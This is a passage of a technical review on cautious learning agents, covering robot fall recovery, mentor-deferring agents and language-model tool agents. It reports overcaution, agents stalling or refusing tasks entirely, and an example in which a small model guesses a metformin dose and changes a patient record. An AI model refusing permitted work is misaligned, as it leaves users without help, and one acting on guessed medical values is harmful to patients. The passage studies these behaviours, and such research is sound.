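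The protection thus causes a net loss of 22 recoveries. That loss may be acceptable if engineers have already tested the old behaviour and don't have the resources to repeat the tests. For a robot still in development, the unprotected version may be better. The method is also not yet reliable over many updates. When Li and colleagues repeated one of the G1 tests twice, the second update failed to start both times. The program searches only for failures that the original controller shares, so it can't repair a failure that its first update caused.

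### One policy for walking and recovery

Several humanoid controllers from 2026 have no selector between policies. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains a single policy to get up, walk and run. Getting up looks so different from running that one set of reference movements suits neither, so the method chooses the reference based on the robot's state. *UniReLo* (2026) avoids a sharp switch by scoring how far the robot has recovered from 0 to 1 and using that score to shift the reward gradually between getting up and following commands.

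*ReLoco* (2026) reports a test in which people kicked a real humanoid robot, Tiangong 3.0, 47 times while it was standing. The robot stayed up five times, its hardware protection shut it down eight times, and it fell and got up by itself 34 times. If the shutdowns count as failures, it recovered in 34 of the 42 cases in which it did not stay up.

These results aren't directly comparable with HWC-Loco's because ReLoco's robot gets up after a fall, whereas HWC-Loco's recovery policy is meant to prevent one. Getting up also doesn't show that the robot resumes its task.

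Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) ran a stricter test in *Around the World*, training one policy for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram four-legged robot that can walk either way up. They dropped or threw it 30 times and counted a success only if it was walking steadily as commanded within five seconds of landing, so landing safely and then standing still would have counted as a failure. The robot succeeded 24 times.

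In simulation, Flores Alvarez and colleagues also trained a version that practised only with small disturbances from an upright start. When upright, it reached 76% of the commanded speed, compared with 98% for the full version. So practising recovery didn't make this robot walk more cautiously, and may have improved its walking. But they trained each version only once, and they note that measuring any performance lost by combining the skills would require comparisons with specialist policies.

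A single policy avoids one problem of hard switching, in which one policy leaves the robot in a state that the next one handles badly. Lin and colleagues list their fixed lower policies as a limitation and expect that training all the levels together would make transitions smoother. But a separate selector is easier to adjust. An engineer who finds HWC-Loco too cautious can retrain the selector with a smaller $\alpha$ in under six hours without changing the other two policies. Ye and colleagues can change the minimum $F$ without retraining. With a single policy, the balance between safety and progress is part of the network, so changing it usually means retraining the whole policy.

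## Can a cautious agent avoid stalling by asking for help?

The robot that kept turning back from a doorway never went through it, so it could not learn whether its risk estimate was right. A selector would not have helped, because choosing between a task policy and a recovery policy adds no information about the doorway. If a person steers the robot through, the task gets done and the robot has a record of a safe passage, so it may not need help next time.

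*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem it calls "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent (a program that learns to choose actions) may need outside information. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee a high reward.

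### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that can leave any decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a trusted policy. The agent has a list of world models, possibly infinite, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from actions. It gives every model a probability, called its weight, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. At each step, the agent does the following:

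1. It takes the world models in order of weight until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among these models. Call this value $Y$.
3. It draws one world model at random according to the weights, draws a model of the mentor in the same way, and calculates the value $X$ of the mentor's policy in that world.
4. It draws a random positive number $Z$. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

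The second step is the max-min objective again, with an uncertainty set that changes with the evidence. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the robot at the doorway has three world models. The numbers are invented, and values run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Weight | Value of going through | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doorway is easy | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The doorway is slow but passable | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
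| The doorway wrecks the robot | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 |

With $\beta$ at 0.95, the robot must consider all three. Going through has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot's own policy is to wait, and $Y$ is 0.2. If the robot is sure the mentor would go through, and $Z$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, it asks for help on about 29% of steps. Once the mentor has taken it through unharmed, the robot can rule out the model in which the doorway wrecks it. The worst-case value of going through rises to 0.6, so the robot's own policy is now to go through, and its chance of asking falls to about 12%.

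Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both on the agent's lists, and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time.

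The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, imagine a copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. No evidence can distinguish the copy from the real world before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the set, every plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

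$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the copy's weight at the start. The designers don't have to describe $E$, although a program must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. If the mentor never causes a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of $E$, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999. Many harmless actions are also new, so such an agent would need help with nearly everything at first. Cohen acknowledges this problem in a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and Cohen is unsure how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, commenting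 on the post, warns that the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor, in which case it would work only as fast as the mentor.

### With nobody to ask

Without a mentor, the robot in the example waits and never learns whether the doorway is safe, so it stalls permanently.

A mentor matters even more when $Y$ is zero, meaning that every policy leads to disaster under some model in the set. The agent's rule then requires it to defer. Without a mentor, all policies tie, and Cohen and Hutter's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent might walk into the doorway. The definition gives waiting no special status, and if the robot has never waited in this corridor, waiting is as unprecedented as going through. A designer who removes the mentor therefore has to supply a default action known to be safe.

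Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can always fall back on abstaining. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and is unpredictable elsewhere. Cautious learning without a mentor can succeed, but if every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no method can guarantee that its average loss relative to the best policy shrinks to zero.

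### How quickly the need for help fades

Cohen and Hutter's results describe the long run and give no rates. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove rates for a simpler design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as $-L$. Once the agent regularly receives high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It maximises ordinary expected value, and a mentor takes over whenever the best available value falls to −1 or below. With $L$ at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ for ever is enough for the mentor to take over.

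Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of these safety handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $w$ is the starting weight of the true world. But protection against more complicated events needs a larger $L$. Each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises an event doubles the $L$ required for the guarantee, and so doubles this limit on handovers.

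A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from good strategies it would not have tried. These takeovers become rarer but longer over time. At step $t$, one begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. This share eventually goes to zero, but too slowly to be practical with a human mentor.

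Another approach is to imitate the mentor. The learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks for help with the remaining probability. If it gives 0.6 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right, it asks 10% of the time. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the cubes of these asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking can exceed 10% on only a finite number of steps.

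### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues prove limits on both lost reward and requests for help, in a setting where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. They measure *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then go their own ways. An agent that chooses Hell while the mentor chooses Heaven therefore has a very large regret. The proof makes these assumptions:

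- The mentor answers before the agent has to act.
- The agent observes the full state and can measure how far it is from states it has asked about.
- An answer from one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Using it at a distance $D$ changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most $LD$, for some constant $L$ (unrelated to the reward of $-L$ above).
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

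At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor what to do, follows the answer and records it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep training the algorithm.

Suppose a walking robot meets steps of different heights and can climb over them or go round. The mentor climbs steps of up to 11 centimetres, and the threshold is 3 centimetres. Leaving out the random questions, the first six steps might go like this:

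| Step height | Proposal | Nearest record of that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | climb | none | asks, mentor climbs |
| 8 cm | climb | 6 cm | climbs alone |
| 14 cm | climb | 6 cm | asks, mentor goes round |
| 13 cm | go round | 14 cm | goes round alone |
| 10 cm | climb | 6 cm | asks, mentor climbs |
| 12 cm | climb | 10 cm | climbs alone |

The last decision is a mistake, since the mentor would have gone round. If $L$ is 0.01 per centimetre, the assumption about similar states implies that climbing raises the chance of a fall by at most two percentage points. A threshold of 1.5 centimetres would have prevented the mistake, but the robot would have asked five times instead of three.

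For a run of $T$ steps with states described by $n$ numbers, Plaut and colleagues set the threshold to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret and the number of questions then grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Both therefore shrink toward zero as a share of $T$, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance while becoming self-sufficient. But the share shrinks very slowly when $n$ is large. Ignoring the constants, after a million steps it is 3% when $n$ is 1, 53% when $n$ is 10, and 95% when $n$ is 127, which is how many numbers the service robot of Malmir and colleagues observes. This is because the agent has to ask about examples throughout the space of states, and a space ten thresholds wide in each direction has $10^n$ regions to cover.

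These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might meet only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of initial examples would considerably reduce the number of questions. They also point out that the proof requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which remains a major open problem. An imperfect detector can miss a new danger and cause an accident, or raise so many alarms that the robot constantly asks for help.

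### Language-model agents that refuse, guess or ask

An agent that uses software tools can often pause to ask a question, so it should be easier to help than a robot in motion. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested agents built on language models in ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are typical scores:

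| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

In this setting, an agent stalls when it refuses a task completely. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and changed the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

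Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to prefer the better of two recorded attempts, judged by safety, helpfulness or both. Across all the resulting versions, safety gains came with helpfulness losses, in a roughly linear relationship ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals at once gave results on the same line. A second round of training on helpfulness preserved 84% of the safety gain, but the models remained much less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone.

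The tasks themselves don't force this trade-off. The two scores had almost no correlation in the recorded attempts used for training ($R^2 = 0.01$), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. The smaller models were trained on examples of asking for help and gathering information, yet they didn't learn to do well on both scores. Plaut doesn't determine the cause. Training on both goals had fewer usable pairs of attempts, and the study covers only one training method and one benchmark, so larger models or more data might produce a different result.

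### Calling a stronger policy

The helper can also be another program. In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a small policy with 450 million parameters controls a simulated robot arm, and a policy about nine times as large is available as a backup. A small network reads the first policy's internal activity and estimates whether the attempt will fail. If the estimate crosses a threshold after the first fifth of the attempt, the larger policy takes over at the end of the current block of ten actions and keeps control for at least three blocks.

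Chen ran 700 attempts under each rule, with matching starting conditions. The small policy alone failed 646 times and succeeded 54 times. In the table, "rescued" is the number of failures that became successes, and "spoiled" is the number of successes that became failures.

| When the larger policy takes over | Rescued | Spoiled | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the network predicts failure | 65 of 646 | 10 of 54 | 15.6% |
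| Equally often, ignoring the prediction | 30 of 646 | 17 of 54 | 9.6% |
| At random moments | 33 of 646 | 10 of 54 | 11.0% |

The larger policy was active for 38% of steps under the first rule and for about as many under the other two. With similar amounts of help, good timing rescued roughly twice as many attempts as bad timing. But 90% of the failures remained, and handing over control ruined almost a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded. Using the larger policy throughout rescued 31.9% of the failures, so the main reason to call it only occasionally is to save computation.

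Calling for help may not have been the best response to the warning. AEGIS rescued 10.1%, while a comparison version that returned the arm to an earlier state and let the small policy try again rescued 15.5%. However, the paper elsewhere describes this version as using a strong policy, so it isn't clear what the comparison shows. Both policies also did far worse than in a pilot on the same set of tasks, where the small one succeeded about a third of the time and the large one about 95%. The results are good evidence that timing matters, but weak evidence about how much a stronger policy can help when both are working well.

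### Wrong, overloaded and slow helpers

Asking for help does not prevent stalling if the mentor is too cautious. If the mentor always waits at the doorway, a robot that also waits has zero regret. Cohen and Hutter's agent can outperform its mentor, but with a high enough $\beta$ it would probably never go through the doorway first.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent learns to match the best of its mentors, so having several helps performance. Having several also makes safety harder, because the guarantee against a new event holds only until one of the mentors causes it. Every mentor therefore has to be safe, but a mentor only needs to know a safe action and doesn't have to recognise every danger.

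Mentors can also give wrong answers. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated a mistaken expert, whose data usually came from a randomly chosen wrong action. Learning from this expert reduced regret much more slowly and, in the worst case, not at all. A deliberately misleading expert could leave the agent worse off than if it had no information, because the agent came to believe something false about its environment.

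Even a reliable person can help only a limited number of robots. If twenty robots each ask twice an hour and each question takes two minutes, one operator has 80 minutes of work every hour, and the queue grows all day. The proofs that questions become rarer apply to one agent over a long run, so a whole fleet can still ask at once when it moves into a new building or the lights go out.

The models of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues also leave out delay, since the mentor always answers within the same step. A robot that is stable on both feet can wait for a remote operator, but a driverless car that stops just after a bend may not be able to wait safely, and a request to send firefighters to a burning house needs a quick answer.

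A humanoid that stumbles may hit the floor within half a second, before a person could react. It needs an onboard recovery policy to regain its balance, and can then ask how to get past the step that tripped it. A second program on the same computer could respond faster than a person, but a handover like the one in AEGIS could still be delayed by waiting for the current block of actions to end. With ten-action blocks at 50 actions a second, that wait could take up to a fifth of a second, or 40% of the half second available.
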